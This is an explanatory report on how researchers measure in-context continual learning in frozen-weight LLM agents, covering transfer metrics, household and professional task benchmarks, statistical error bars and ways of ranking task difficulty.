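# Measuring in-context continual learning in LLM agents with sequences of tasks of rising difficulty

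## What does it mean for an agent to learn from its prompt?

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent does in-context continual learning when it improves over a series of tasks while the language model inside it stays unchanged. Software records what happens as the agent works through some tasks, then adds that record to the text the model reads before a later task. If the agent does better than it would have without the record, it has learned something from the earlier tasks. Researchers have built tests to measure how much agents learn this way, and several recent ones start with easy tasks and move to hard ones.

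### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, write the model as a function, y = LM(c), where c is the context and y is the output. The function keeps nothing between calls, so c must include anything from an earlier conversation that the model is to use. The maximum length of c is called the context window and is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

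An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The software around the model is called the harness. It builds the prompt, carries out the actions and stores what the agent keeps between tasks. Pan and colleagues also include choosing tools, recovering from errors and deciding when a run may stop. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness more narrowly, as a system for managing context that should supply, at every step, everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. The narrower definition suits this report well because a model with fixed weights can benefit from earlier tasks only if the harness puts some trace of them into the current prompt.

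The fullest trace is a trajectory, the complete record of one attempt at a task with every observation and every action in order.

### Learning with the weights fixed

The older way to teach a trained model a new task is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed how well a model could do new tasks without fine-tuning. They gave GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, a prompt containing a few worked examples and a new question, and let it continue the text. On the quiz dataset TriviaQA, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with an instruction and no examples, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Its weights stayed the same throughout. Doing better because of material in the prompt is called in-context learning.

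GPT-3's 2,048-token context window typically fit 10 to 100 short examples. It would have had little room for the trajectories of an agent that acts and reads the results dozens of times.

In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or only recognises a pattern it met in training. Tests of agents have the same ambiguity. If an agent scores higher after reading old trajectories, it may have learned how a particular simulated house works, or it may only have recognised which of its existing skills to apply.

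The team behind *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test made of professional assignments, offers a single rule that covers both ways of learning:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for the stored state, meaning everything the harness retains outside the weights, such as notes, skill files and old trajectories. The experience e consists of records of interaction together with any feedback on them. U is the procedure that turns all this into a new θ and a new s, and n counts updates (one task may involve several). Fine-tuning changes θ. With frozen weights the rule becomes

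Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

and only the stored state moves.

Suppose an agent books a meeting and the calendar tool rejects the date because the month must come first. The agent corrects the date and succeeds. The experience e is the rejected call, the error message and the call that worked. The update U might be an instruction to write down anything worth keeping, and the new s is the notes file with one more line in it. At the next booking, the harness places the file in the prompt. If the harness fails to retrieve the line, or the line is in the prompt but doesn't affect what the model does, performance stays the same even though s has changed. So a test has to measure later behaviour, because a growing notes file is only weak evidence that the agent has learned.

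Deleting the file returns the agent to its starting state, so experimenters can compare a stateful run, in which the agent keeps what it stored from earlier tasks, with a stateless run, in which the harness wipes the store before each task. However, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) does not count a frozen model with a transient context as a continual learner, though it grants that external memory can persist.

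### The older aims of continual learning

Continual learning means improving over a sequence of tasks while keeping what one learned earlier. "Lifelong learning" is the same aim over long spans of time. The field grew out of a failure that McCloskey and Cohen reported in 1989. They trained a small neural network on sums involving the number one, then on sums involving two. After one round of training on the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. The new training had overwritten the weights that stored the earlier learning, an effect now called catastrophic forgetting.

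Researchers in the 1990s added a more hopeful aim, that old learning should make new learning easier. Ring's *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments* (1994) described learning ever more complicated skills by building on earlier ones, which introduced the idea of rising difficulty. Thrun's *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* (1995) made a comparison that present-day tests still resemble. Programs had to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after seeing one picture of each. Those without other experience were right about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Of the four methods that could also draw on pictures of five other objects, three reached about 75% and one reached 62%. With 20 training examples the advantage shrank, as one would expect, because earlier experience had less to add.

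Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, turned these aims into measurements. A learner goes through T tasks in order, and after each one the experimenter tests it on all T. Let R(i, j) be its accuracy on task j just after it has learned task i, and let b(i) be the accuracy on task i of a network with random weights. Then

backward transfer = average over i = 1, …, T−1 of [R(T, i) − R(i, i)]

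forward transfer = average over i = 2, …, T of [R(i−1, i) − b(i)]

Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. If a learner scores 80% on task 1 right after learning it and 50% at the end of the sequence, that task contributes −30 points. A large negative average across tasks is called forgetting. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on later ones. The baseline b, the score of a randomly initialized network, doesn't suit a language agent, because a trained model can often do the new task already. For these agents, the baseline should instead be the zero-shot score, which is the agent's score with no earlier task experience in the prompt.

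### How the aims passed to language agents

A language model does not change once training ends. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents*, a survey by Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), presents agents as a way around this, since an agent can act, observe the consequences and store them. The survey contrasts catastrophic forgetting with the opposite problem, loss of plasticity, in which a system retains old knowledge but cannot learn new things.

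Freezing the weights prevents the kind of forgetting described in 1989, because nothing overwrites them, but tasks can still interfere with each other. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analysed a much simplified transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that reads several small prediction problems in one prompt. In their model, the answer to the current problem draws equally on the examples from every problem so far. Earlier problems help when they resemble the current one. Otherwise, they bias the answer towards an average of all the problems, and adding more examples of each does not remove that bias. Answers to an early problem can also get worse after the model reads later ones, so it can forget even though its weights do not change. A one-layer model doing linear regression is much simpler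 than an agent tidying a house, so the result shows that such interference can happen but gives little indication of how large it is in practice.

*CLIN* (Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first agents to attempt all this with a frozen model, GPT-4. The agent, also called CLIN, short for "continual learning from interactions", worked in ScienceWorld, a text simulation with goals such as boiling a liquid or growing a plant. After each attempt, the model reviewed the trajectory and rewrote a short memory of cause and effect, in sentences of the form "X is necessary to Y" or "X does not contribute to Y". Before moving to a new setting, it condensed the memories from its best attempts into more general ones, turning a line about a lighter and a metal pot into one about heat sources and containers.

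When CLIN met a familiar kind of task in an unseen environment, its average score rose from 48.6 to 52.7 out of 100. On new tasks in a familiar environment it gained 13 points, though Majumder and colleagues chose pairs of related tasks, such as boiling and freezing, where knowing that the apple juice is in the fridge helps with both. The results in new environments were very uneven, with scores rising on nine of the 18 tasks and falling on the other nine. One pick-and-place task went from 55 to 100 and another from 92.5 to 59.2. These figures are for a 2023 model and are now mainly of historical interest, but a positive average could combine large gains and losses in later results too.

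### The basic test

Most of the experiments in this area are variations on one procedure.

1. The agent works on one or more easier tasks.
2. The harness keeps the records. It may keep the trajectories whole and place them in the prompt for the next task, which is experience replay in the sense used for these agents. Or the agent may write a skill summary, a short text about what it learned, to stand in for the trajectories.
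3. The agent attempts a harder task that it has not seen, with those records in its prompt. It has a step budget, the largest number of actions it may take before the attempt counts as a failure.
4. The same model in the same harness attempts the same harder task zero-shot, and the experimenter compares the two scores.

The difference is the gain, which *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses to separate learning from prior ability. In older terminology, the procedure measures only forward transfer. Measuring forgetting would require retesting the agent on the easier tasks at the end.

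Two tasks in a simulated home from *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) show how this works. The paper presents them as separate examples, and they are paired here only for illustration. In the easier task, someone is about to watch a film and wants the ceiling light off and the media cabinet open. At each step, the agent gets a new picture of the room and picks one of four new actions. Each goal takes three actions in a fixed order: looking at the object, walking to it and operating it. Walking to the light before looking at it fails, and so does switching it off from across the room. The task and the options are deliberately worded to hide this order, so the agent has to find it by trying.

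In the harder task, someone is going to bed, and the agent has four goals: the lamp off, the study desk open for the morning, the bedside drawer shut and an old remote control in the bin. Achieving them takes at least twelve actions. An agent with the film-night trajectory in its prompt can try looking, walking and operating in that order from the start, while a zero-shot agent has to use some of its limited steps to discover the order.

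The second task is harder because an agent that simply repeats the first can succeed by copying its old list of actions. Majumder and colleagues give an example from an earlier agent, Reflexion, which wrote itself a note to go to desk 1 and find the lamp. The note helps on a second try in the same room but is useless or harmful anywhere else. CLIN's scores suggest how much repetition can inflate an agent's results. With no help from other tasks, up to five attempts at the same task in the same environment raised its average by more than 13 points, from 48.6 to 62.2, while experience in other environments raised it by 4.

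Repeating the film-night actions would not complete the bedtime task, which involves different objects and more of them, so the agent must adapt what it did before or combine pieces of it. Huang and colleagues base their test on this principle, which they call compositional generalization, the ability to solve a new problem by recombining parts learned separately. A harder task also leaves room to measure improvement, since an agent that already succeeds zero-shot cannot raise its success rate. However, the design only partly prevents copying, because the bedtime task contains the same three-action pattern four times, and an agent could follow it as a template without working out anything new about the house.

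The procedure extends from a pair of tasks to a task stream, a fixed sequence that one agent takes in order. *Continual Learning Exam* uses 120 gated ladders of five levels each, where a level opens only after the agent has passed the one before. Each level is a new assignment within the same job, and it may draw on a file the agent produced earlier, a preference the client has already expressed, or a mistake the agent could already have made.

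## Do agents that have solved easier tasks do better on harder ones?

Agents that have solved easier tasks mostly do better on harder ones, at least in the most direct test so far. Huang and colleagues gave agents the records of two easy household tasks before a hard one, and the success rate on hard tasks rose for every pairing of model and harness in their main table. With whole trajectories in the prompt, the gains ranged from 5 to 41 percentage points. The smallest gain could easily be due to chance, and whether the benefit persists as tasks get harder depends on how the benefit is measured.

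### How EmbodiedCLBench works

The images of the benchmark's simulated home come from the platform described in *TongSIM* (2025), which has over 100 multi-room indoor scenes. Each task combines small household goals, such as turning off the television. Huang and colleagues call each goal an "atomic action", although it normally takes three steps (looking, walking and operating). The benchmark has 168 basic tasks, which combine two atomic actions and so take at least six steps, and 100 advanced tasks, which combine four and take at least twelve.

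Basic tasks cover six kinds of housework, from handling objects and opening drawers to setting up a room for an activity. Advanced tasks combine several of these.

Huang and colleagues built a graph in advance of the states a task can pass through, and the agent chooses from four written options at each state rather than moving freely through the simulator. Each state also comes with a picture. One option follows the shortest path. The others are either detours, which the agent can carry out but which take longer, or invalid actions, which are impossible in that state. For example, when an agent has looked at the ceiling light and walked up to it, the best choice is to switch it off. Stepping closer or checking the television would be a detour, and glancing up at the light again is invalid.

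Preparing the graph beforehand makes runs easy to compare, because every agent in a given state sees the same picture and the same options. It also makes the test narrower than real housework, because the agent never has to think of an action for itself or control a robot arm.

A language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, wrote the task descriptions and options in three passes. In the last pass, it looked for wording patterns that recurred across steps, such as correct options always being shorter, because an agent that can see its own history could use them to pick answers without looking at the pictures. Three people then checked each item, and Huang and colleagues kept only those that all three approved.

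The correct options still seem to share some patterns of wording. The paper prints three complete tasks, which contain eight steps where the right choice is to turn to a new object. In six of the eight, the correct option describes that object as the "first" or "next" thing to deal with, and none of the wrong options at those steps does so. An agent with an old trajectory in its prompt could learn this phrasing as well as the order of looking, walking and operating. Three tasks are too few to show how common the pattern is, but some gains may come from it rather than from knowledge about houses.

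### The three conditions

Each agent attempts the advanced tasks in three conditions: zero-shot, with the trajectories of two related basic tasks in its prompt, and with only its own skill summary of the basic tasks. Huang and colleagues call only the condition with full trajectories "in-context learning", but the summary is also in the prompt, so both count as in-context learning here.

While learning, an agent may take six steps more than the shortest path, so it has up to 12 steps for a basic task. When tested, it may take only three more, so it has 15 steps for an advanced task.

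### What the agents scored

Zero-shot, the agents completed between 3% and 12% of the advanced tasks. An agent choosing at random would complete about one in 80,000 within its budget, assuming that each wrong choice only wasted a step. The zero-shot agents therefore already had considerable relevant ability, but their scores could still rise by at least 88 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues tested four harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Hermes Agent from Nous Research, and the open-source assistant OpenClaw. The models were Qwen3.8-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. GPT-5.6-Terra had both the largest and the smallest gains from trajectories, 41 points in Codex and 5 in Hermes. Skill summaries also helped, and neither form of experience was consistently better.

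The gap between Codex and Hermes is striking because the model had the same weights in both. Models can benefit from experience in Hermes, since Qwen3.8-Flash gained at least 28 points from trajectories there in a separate experiment on longer tasks. The weak result seems specific to this combination of model and harness, and its cause can't be determined from the scores alone.

In another household experiment, results also depended on the pairing. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiExp*, had one model turn old trajectories into a bank of advice for another model to use. Advice written by a Qwen model worked better for a larger agent, and advice written by a GPT model worked better for a smaller one. A gain measured with one model in one harness is therefore a poor guide to the gain from another pairing.

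### Which gains are too small to trust

A score on 100 tasks is an estimate, and a different 100 tasks would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a success rate p measured on n tasks:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 tasks, the standard error is about 2 percentage points at a success rate of 5% and 5 points at 50%. The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference.

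Hermes with GPT-5.6-Terra gained 5 points, with a standard error of 3 to 5 points depending on where its zero-shot score lies in the 3–12% range. The 95% confidence interval extends at least 6 points either way, so it includes zero. Codex's gain of 41 points is too large to attribute to chance, since its standard error is at most about 6 points. A rise from 10% to 20% is barely significant at the 95% level, so gains of less than about ten points in this table are too small to trust on their own.

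This calculation is stricter than it needs to be because it ignores that the agents attempted the same tasks in each condition. A paired comparison counts how many tasks went from failure to success and how many went the other way. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends paired comparisons because they can detect smaller differences from the same data.

Gu and colleagues report the counts needed for a paired comparison. Of 300 household tasks, the agent succeeded with stored experience on 62 that it had failed without it, and failed 8 that it had succeeded on without it. This is a net gain of 18 percentage points in success rate. The standard error of the gain is 2.6 points when the results are paired by task. Treating the two sets of results as independent would give 3.9.

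Huang and colleagues give no such counts, but even a paired comparison could not make the 5-point gain statistically significant. At best, the agent solved five tasks with experience that it failed without it, and failed none that it had solved without it. If experience had no effect, five changes would still all go in the same direction one time in 16 (6.25%), which is above the usual 5% threshold. If experience also made the agent fail some tasks, the evidence would be weaker.

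An exact count like this also avoids a weakness of the standard formula for error bars, which relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. For a score of 3 out of 100, for example, the formula gives an interval that starts slightly below zero, even though a score can't be negative.

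An agent's score can also vary by chance when it repeats the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 problems without changing anything. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Other things being equal, scores on a test with a fifth as many tasks would vary more than twice as much. EmbodiedCLBench may contain an example of this. OpenClaw with Qwen3.8-Flash scores 5% zero-shot in the main table, but the zero-shot scores in a later experiment on the number of earlier tasks, which includes the same pairing, are 8% to 10%.

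Repetition also complicates the paired counts, because some tasks change from success to failure by chance. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this happens by rerunning an agent without any memory. Averaged over eight sets of tasks, it failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it had solved in most of its earlier attempts. Such failures matter little for the advanced household tasks, where an agent that starts with a success rate of 3% to 12% has few successes to lose. They would matter much more on tasks the agent already tends to solve.

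### Does the benefit shrink as tasks get harder?

Huang and colleagues varied the difficulty by building advanced tasks with three, four, five and six atomic actions, and ran Hermes with Qwen3.8-Flash on each group. Zero-shot success fell from 28% with three atomic actions to 4% with six. With trajectories in the prompt, success fell from 72% with three to 42% with four and 32% with six. Agents with skill summaries succeeded on 26% of the tasks with six.

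The gain over zero-shot performance dropped at first and then settled at around 30 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that difficulty affects the benefit of earlier experience less than it affects zero-shot performance.

One reason for doubt is that zero-shot success started at only 28%, so it could not have fallen as far as the score with trajectories, which lost 40 points. It fell 24 points, to 4%. Once the zero-shot score is close to zero, the gain nearly equals the score with experience, so a flat gain mainly means that the score with experience has levelled off.

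The room for improvement also grew. An agent that scores 28% zero-shot can gain at most 72 points, while one that scores 4% can gain 96. Researchers in education use a measure called normalised gain to allow for this. *Putting the “learning” in “pre-learning”*, a study of medical training, gives a simple example. Without extra preparation, 11% of learners prepared an insertion kit correctly, which left 89 points of possible improvement. With preparation, 59% did, a gain of 48 points and so 54% of what was possible. For agents the measure is

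share of room = (score with experience − zero-shot score) / (100 − zero-shot score)

As a share of the points available, the benefit of trajectories fell from 61% (44 of 72) with three atomic actions to 29% (28 of 96) with six.

The same four success rates support other answers too:

| Measure | Three atomic actions | Six atomic actions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot success | 28% | 4% |
| Success with trajectories | 72% | 32% |
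| Gain in points | 44 | 28 |
| Share of the room above zero-shot | 61% | 29% |
| Success as a multiple of zero-shot | 2.6 | 8 |
| Estimated gain per atomic action | 24 points | 24 points |

The benefit falls when measured in points or as a share of the room for improvement, but triples when measured as a ratio of the two scores. Epidemiologists know this problem well. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, when two factors both influence an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of two scales, the additive (differences) or the multiplicative (ratios). Difficulty and experience both influence success here, so the benefit of experience must vary with difficulty on at least one of these scales. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* makes a related point about probabilities, which must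 lie between zero and one: two factors can simply add together on one scale and appear to interact on another.

The last row of the table offers one way to understand the pattern. Suppose an agent completes each atomic action with the same probability r, regardless of how the others went. It then completes a task of k atomic actions with probability r to the power k, so we can calculate r from its score. Zero-shot, r is about 65% in the shorter tasks and 58% in the longer ones. With trajectories, it is about 90% and 83%. Experience adds 24 points to r at both lengths.

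So Huang and colleagues may be right about each small goal in a task, even though fewer whole tasks benefit. If the agent improves by the same amount at every atomic action but must get all of them right, its remaining errors accumulate as the task grows. This model is crude because atomic actions in one task share a step budget. With the usual three spare steps, a longer task leaves less room for error per atomic action, which alone could explain why r is lower at six in both conditions.

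Sampling error limits what we can conclude from these runs. Huang and colleagues do not state how many tasks they used at each level, but every percentage they quote is even, which would be consistent with 50 tasks per level. If so, the drop in the gain from 44 to 28 points has a standard error of roughly 9 to 11 points, so the true gain could have stayed the same or fallen by twice as much. The drop in the share of room, from 61% to 29%, is more than twice its standard error and so less likely to be chance.

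The share of room is the more useful measure for someone who needs whole tasks done. It is the net proportion of would-be failures that become successes with experience. This was about six in ten for the shorter tasks and three in ten for the longer ones, so it would mislead such a person to say that the benefit hardly depends on difficulty.

Long tasks sometimes benefit at least as much from stored experience as ordinary ones. In one of the two simulators that Gu and colleagues used, stored experience raised success from 90% to 94% on ordinary tasks and from 40% to 70% on long ones. The gain on long tasks was much larger in percentage points, but the difference is modest when measured by the fall in failure rate, which was 40% on ordinary tasks and 50% on long ones. Each group had only 50 tasks. The stored experience also came from tasks of every kind, so the result doesn't show whether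 solving easier tasks helps agents with harder ones.

The form of the experience mattered a lot in that simulator. Gu and colleagues' full system stored advice about each subgoal, with the conditions under which it applied, and checked that each subgoal had succeeded before moving on. When they instead retrieved experience at the level of whole trajectories, without those checks, overall success rose only from 50% to 54%, and success on long tasks fell from 40% to 36%. Whole trajectories helped much more in EmbodiedCLBench, perhaps because nearly all of them show the same three-step pattern that the next task requires. Gains should be smaller where tasks share less structure.

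### Had the agents really solved the easier tasks?

The agents in EmbodiedCLBench always attempted the basic tasks first but did not necessarily complete them. Their zero-shot success rate on these tasks is only about 50%, and Huang and colleagues do not say that they removed failed attempts before building the prompts. If half the attempts failed and failures were independent, a quarter of the prompts would contain two failures and half would contain one. The true proportions are probably lower, because the larger step budget in the learning phase gives agents more chances to recover.

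If failed attempts were kept, the experiment measures what agents gain from trying easier tasks, which is slightly different from what they gain from solving them. A failed attempt may still be useful. For example, an agent that turned off the light but ran out of steps before opening the cabinet has a record of one complete atomic action and of the choices that did not work.

Other experiments suggest that an agent can benefit from failures if it draws the right lesson from them. Gu and colleagues split failed trajectories into subgoals, keeping what had worked and noting which actions to avoid. Their agent succeeded on 62.7% of 300 tasks with advice from successful trajectories alone, and on 68.0% when they added advice from failures. The 5.3-point difference is about 1.4 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent, so the improvement is plausible but not firmly established.

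Lee and colleagues compared short lessons from successful and failed runs in a crafting game and a science simulator. Lessons from failures alone helped more than lessons from successes alone, and using both was best. But when agents received only the lessons, without the original records, lessons from failures also made them fail more of the tasks they could already solve (9.3% in the game and 9.4% in the simulator). A failed run doesn't show which of its many actions caused the failure, so the model that writes the lesson has to guess. One lesson from a failed run ruled out a crafting procedure that worked, and the agent followed the lesson and failed.

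Including failed attempts may affect full trajectories differently from summaries. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) tested whether agents could recognise questions that have no answer. Condensed trajectories worked best for both models tested when they came only from successes, while abstract principles worked best for one model when they came only from failures. If household agents behave the same way, failed attempts at the basic tasks would have lowered results in EmbodiedCLBench more for trajectories than for skill summaries. Agents that had actually solved the easier tasks might then gain more than the main table shows.

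## How is one task judged harder than another?

Test designers rank tasks by the length of the shortest solution, the number of skills that solution combines, the task's source dataset, a language model's rating, an expert's judgement, or how often agents fail. These rankings often agree on average but differ on many individual tasks. Only failure rates directly measure what agents find hard, though agents may also fail because a task is faulty or strictly graded.

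To test whether an agent learns from easier tasks, researchers need to judge both which tasks are harder and which tasks help with others, because an easier task may not prepare an agent for a harder one. For example, tidying a simulated house is easier than proving a theorem but doesn't help an agent prove it.

### Counting steps and skills

Huang and colleagues find the shortest solution to each of their household tasks with a breadth-first search, which checks every state an agent can reach in one action, then in two, and so on until it finds the goal. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion or on any agent's ability. However, the search needs a complete map of the task's possible states, which is feasible for a simulated room but not for drafting a contract.

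Counting steps also treats every step as equally hard, and counting skills treats every combination of the same size as equally hard. EmbodiedCLBench can't show which count matters more, because tasks with more atomic actions always have more steps too, and either could explain why agents succeed less often. Success also didn't fall evenly as tasks got longer. When the prompt included trajectories, three quarters of the drop between three and six atomic actions occurred between three and four.

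### Estimating how long a person would take

*SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) grades software issues (bug reports and change requests) by the estimated time a person would need to fix them. The estimates fall into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The benchmark has 273 issues from eight Python projects, arranged in one sequence per project.

The sequences order issues by both date and difficulty. These can conflict, since some of a project's early issues may be among its hardest, and the paper describes the order as easiest first in one place and as strictly chronological in another. Difficulty can rise only a little, because people would need less than an hour for 259 of the 273 issues. All 50 issues from the web framework Django are in the easiest band, so they can only be ordered by date.

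Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the time bands are subjective. To find issues where solving one might help with solving another, they looked for fixes that change the same files. The share of issues with a possible link of this kind ranges from 13% to 59%, depending on the project. This measure is also rough, because two fixes can change the same file for unrelated reasons and related fixes can be in different files.

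The time people take to complete a task predicts its difficulty for agents to some extent. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues found that difficulty estimated from agents' results rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. Going from 15 minutes to 30 would then add as much difficulty as going from two hours to four.

The relationship between human time and difficulty for agents is weaker in general computer use. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, two annotators estimated how long a skilled user would need for each task. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents. But 44.4% of the tasks that would take less than half an hour were hard too, often because they demanded careful perception and interaction with the screen. Sorting tasks by human time would therefore put large groups of tasks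 in roughly the right order but place many hard tasks near the start.

### Asking a language model

A language model can cheaply rate the difficulty of thousands of tasks, and its ratings partly predict which ones it will get right. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of questions from a graduate economics exam on a scale of 1 to 10, without solving them. Under ordinary conditions, the models correctly answered 66.6% of the quarter they had rated easiest and 38.1% of the quarter they had rated hardest. The ratings can roughly sort questions by difficulty, but the models got too many of the "hardest" ones right for the ratings to rank individual questions precisely.

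Models are worse at predicting what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compares models' difficulty ratings for exam questions with the measured difficulty of those questions for people. The models' ratings were too low and bunched together, and they were closer to each other than to the human results. Larger models were not reliably better.

Disagreement with students is not a serious problem for a test of agents, because a question can be hard for a student and easy for a model. Bunched ratings are a bigger problem because they barely separate one level of difficulty from the next. Because the models agree with each other, a second model's approval only weakly confirms the first model's ratings.

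Automated ratings may also go out of date. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) tried to detect difficulty ratings in a model's internal activity while it trained on mathematics. As the model improved, ratings derived from people became easier to detect, while those derived from language models became harder. The paper interprets this to mean that automated estimates drift away from real difficulty as models get better.

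### Measuring how often agents fail

The other option is to let many agents attempt the tasks and count their failures. Researchers often combine the results with the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, with

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

In the model, an agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of defensive computer security, applies the model to 250 tasks that every agent attempted four times. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted success rates are 77%, 61% and 42% for the top, middle and bottom tiers of agents. By the formula, a 77% success rate means the top tier's ability is 1.21 above that task's difficulty. On a task 1.21 harder, the top tier would succeed 50% of the time and the bottom tier about 18%. The strongest agent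 is expected to fail more than half its attempts at 66 of the 250 tasks.

A single number per task, β, can describe agents' results well. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), the fitted model gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time. But according to the paper, β reflects everything about a task that affects success, including whether the task is feasible, how strictly it is graded and how familiar it is. A task with a broken grading script would appear extremely hard.

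Failure rates can also hide the learning that a test is meant to detect. If agents learn from early tasks in a stream, they fail less often at later ones, which then look easier than they are. Measuring difficulty in stateless runs, where agents keep nothing from earlier tasks, avoids this.

### How ContinualSkillBench orders its tasks

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a five-step procedure that combined several of these measures to build five streams of 100 tasks, in healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work.

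1. They collected about 30,000 tasks from existing datasets in three tiers. Established question sets supplied the basic tasks, tests of multi-step agent work supplied the middle tier, and complex tests that people evaluate supplied the hardest.
2. A language model listed the skills each task requires and rated its difficulty. Guan and colleagues then filtered the tasks by how relevant they were to the skills they had chosen for each domain.
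3. From the 100 tasks kept in each domain, they drew 200 pairs. GPT-5.4 judged whether doing the first task would help with the second, and whether doing the second would help with the first, answering "yes", "partial" or "no" each time.
4. They turned every "yes" into an arrow from the helpful task to the one it helps. The tasks and arrows together form a directed graph.
5. They grouped the tasks by difficulty, put the easier groups first and deleted any arrow from a harder group to an easier one. Within each group, they repeatedly chose a task with no remaining arrows pointing to it, preferring the one with the most arrows leading out. When a loop left no such task, they chose the remaining task with the most outgoing arrows.

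The finance stream illustrates the intended progression. In the first task, the agent has to find a company's cash holdings for two different years in a table. It then has to give a company's percentage growth in task 35, judge the liquidity of the manufacturer 3M in task 50, and write a program that calculates a company's cost of capital in task 81. An agent that has learned to find the right row, year and unit can use that skill in all four tasks.

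The procedure orders tasks by difficulty group first and uses the graph's arrows only to order tasks within a group. The order therefore depends heavily on the language model's ratings, except in mathematics, where the groups are predefined layers of skill. A task's source is also an uncertain guide to its difficulty. For example, the sources for the basic tier include OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems described in the paper's appendix as high-level mathematics.

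The graph is also sparse. Each domain's 100 tasks make 4,950 possible pairs, and GPT-5.4 judged only 4% of them. It answered "yes" between 76 and 121 times per domain, which gives about one arrow per task. If two tasks have no arrow between them, GPT-5.4 most likely never judged that pair.

Two people checked that all 500 tasks could be carried out and looked for large anomalies in the progression of difficulty. They found no major problems. They also judged 400 of the directional questions without seeing GPT-5.4's answers. After settling their disagreements, they agreed with the model on 89% of these questions, with 95% in finance and 83% in law.

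That check did not cover healthcare, mathematics or office work, and its sample contained few negative answers. GPT-5.4 had answered "no" to 48% of all the finance and law questions, but to only 12% of those sampled. The 89% is therefore better evidence of whether the links GPT-5.4 found are plausible than of how many it missed. The human judges were also predicting whether one task should help with another, and an agent may not benefit as they expect. *PATH-Bench* (2026) instead estimates the links between tasks from measured gains.

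Guan and colleagues separately tested whether their order places related tasks near each other. One language model labelled the main skills each task needs, without seeing the task's position, and another judged which skills were equivalent. On average, 25.7% of a task's main skills had appeared in the previous five tasks, compared with 20.4% when the researchers shuffled the tasks. The order places related tasks closer together, but most of this overlap would exist in any order because the tasks come from the same domain.

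There is less evidence that the tasks get harder. The paper reports scores by domain and grading method but not by difficulty level, so the scores don't show whether agents failed more often at the tasks rated harder.

### How the Continual Learning Exam makes later levels harder

The 120 ladders in *Continual Learning Exam* rely on expert judgement. More than 50 professionals wrote them from their own work, covering 89 job roles in twelve fields. In one ladder, a team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The five levels are:

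1. Compare the old design with the latest version and list the bug fixes that affect the team's chips.
2. Find out whether a counter in the processor can be trusted.
3. Adapt the relevant fixes to the old design and test them.
4. Show a security architect that the patched design is safe.
5. Write a list of known faults for customers who already own the chips.

Later levels use earlier results, such as the list of fixes from level 1 and the patches from level 3. Before accepting a ladder, the exam's team had an AI reviewer attempt it and check, among other things, that difficulty clearly increased. Two human reviewers then had to approve it.

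An expert wrote a checklist for each level, and a submission passes only if it satisfies every item. An AI grader checks the items, and it agreed with human graders on 96.9% of 732 items in a validation sample. The average checklist grows from 18.7 items at level 1 to 36.8 at level 5, so level 5 could have a lower pass rate even if no single part of the work were harder. With checklists of average length, an agent that had a 99% chance of satisfying each item, independently of the others, would pass 83% of the time at level 1 and 69% at level 5.

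Each agent takes all 120 ladders in one fixed order with its weights frozen. It keeps its notes and skills from one ladder to the next, but the files and application records are reset. When it fails a level, the ladder ends and every remaining level counts as failed. An agent that fails level 1 is therefore marked as failing all five levels, even if it could have passed some of the others.

The exam tested 17 configurations, made from four harnesses and eleven models, twice each. In the first run, agents had one submission per level and no diagnostic feedback. In the second, an agent that failed was told which checklist category it had failed and could revise its work and resubmit once.

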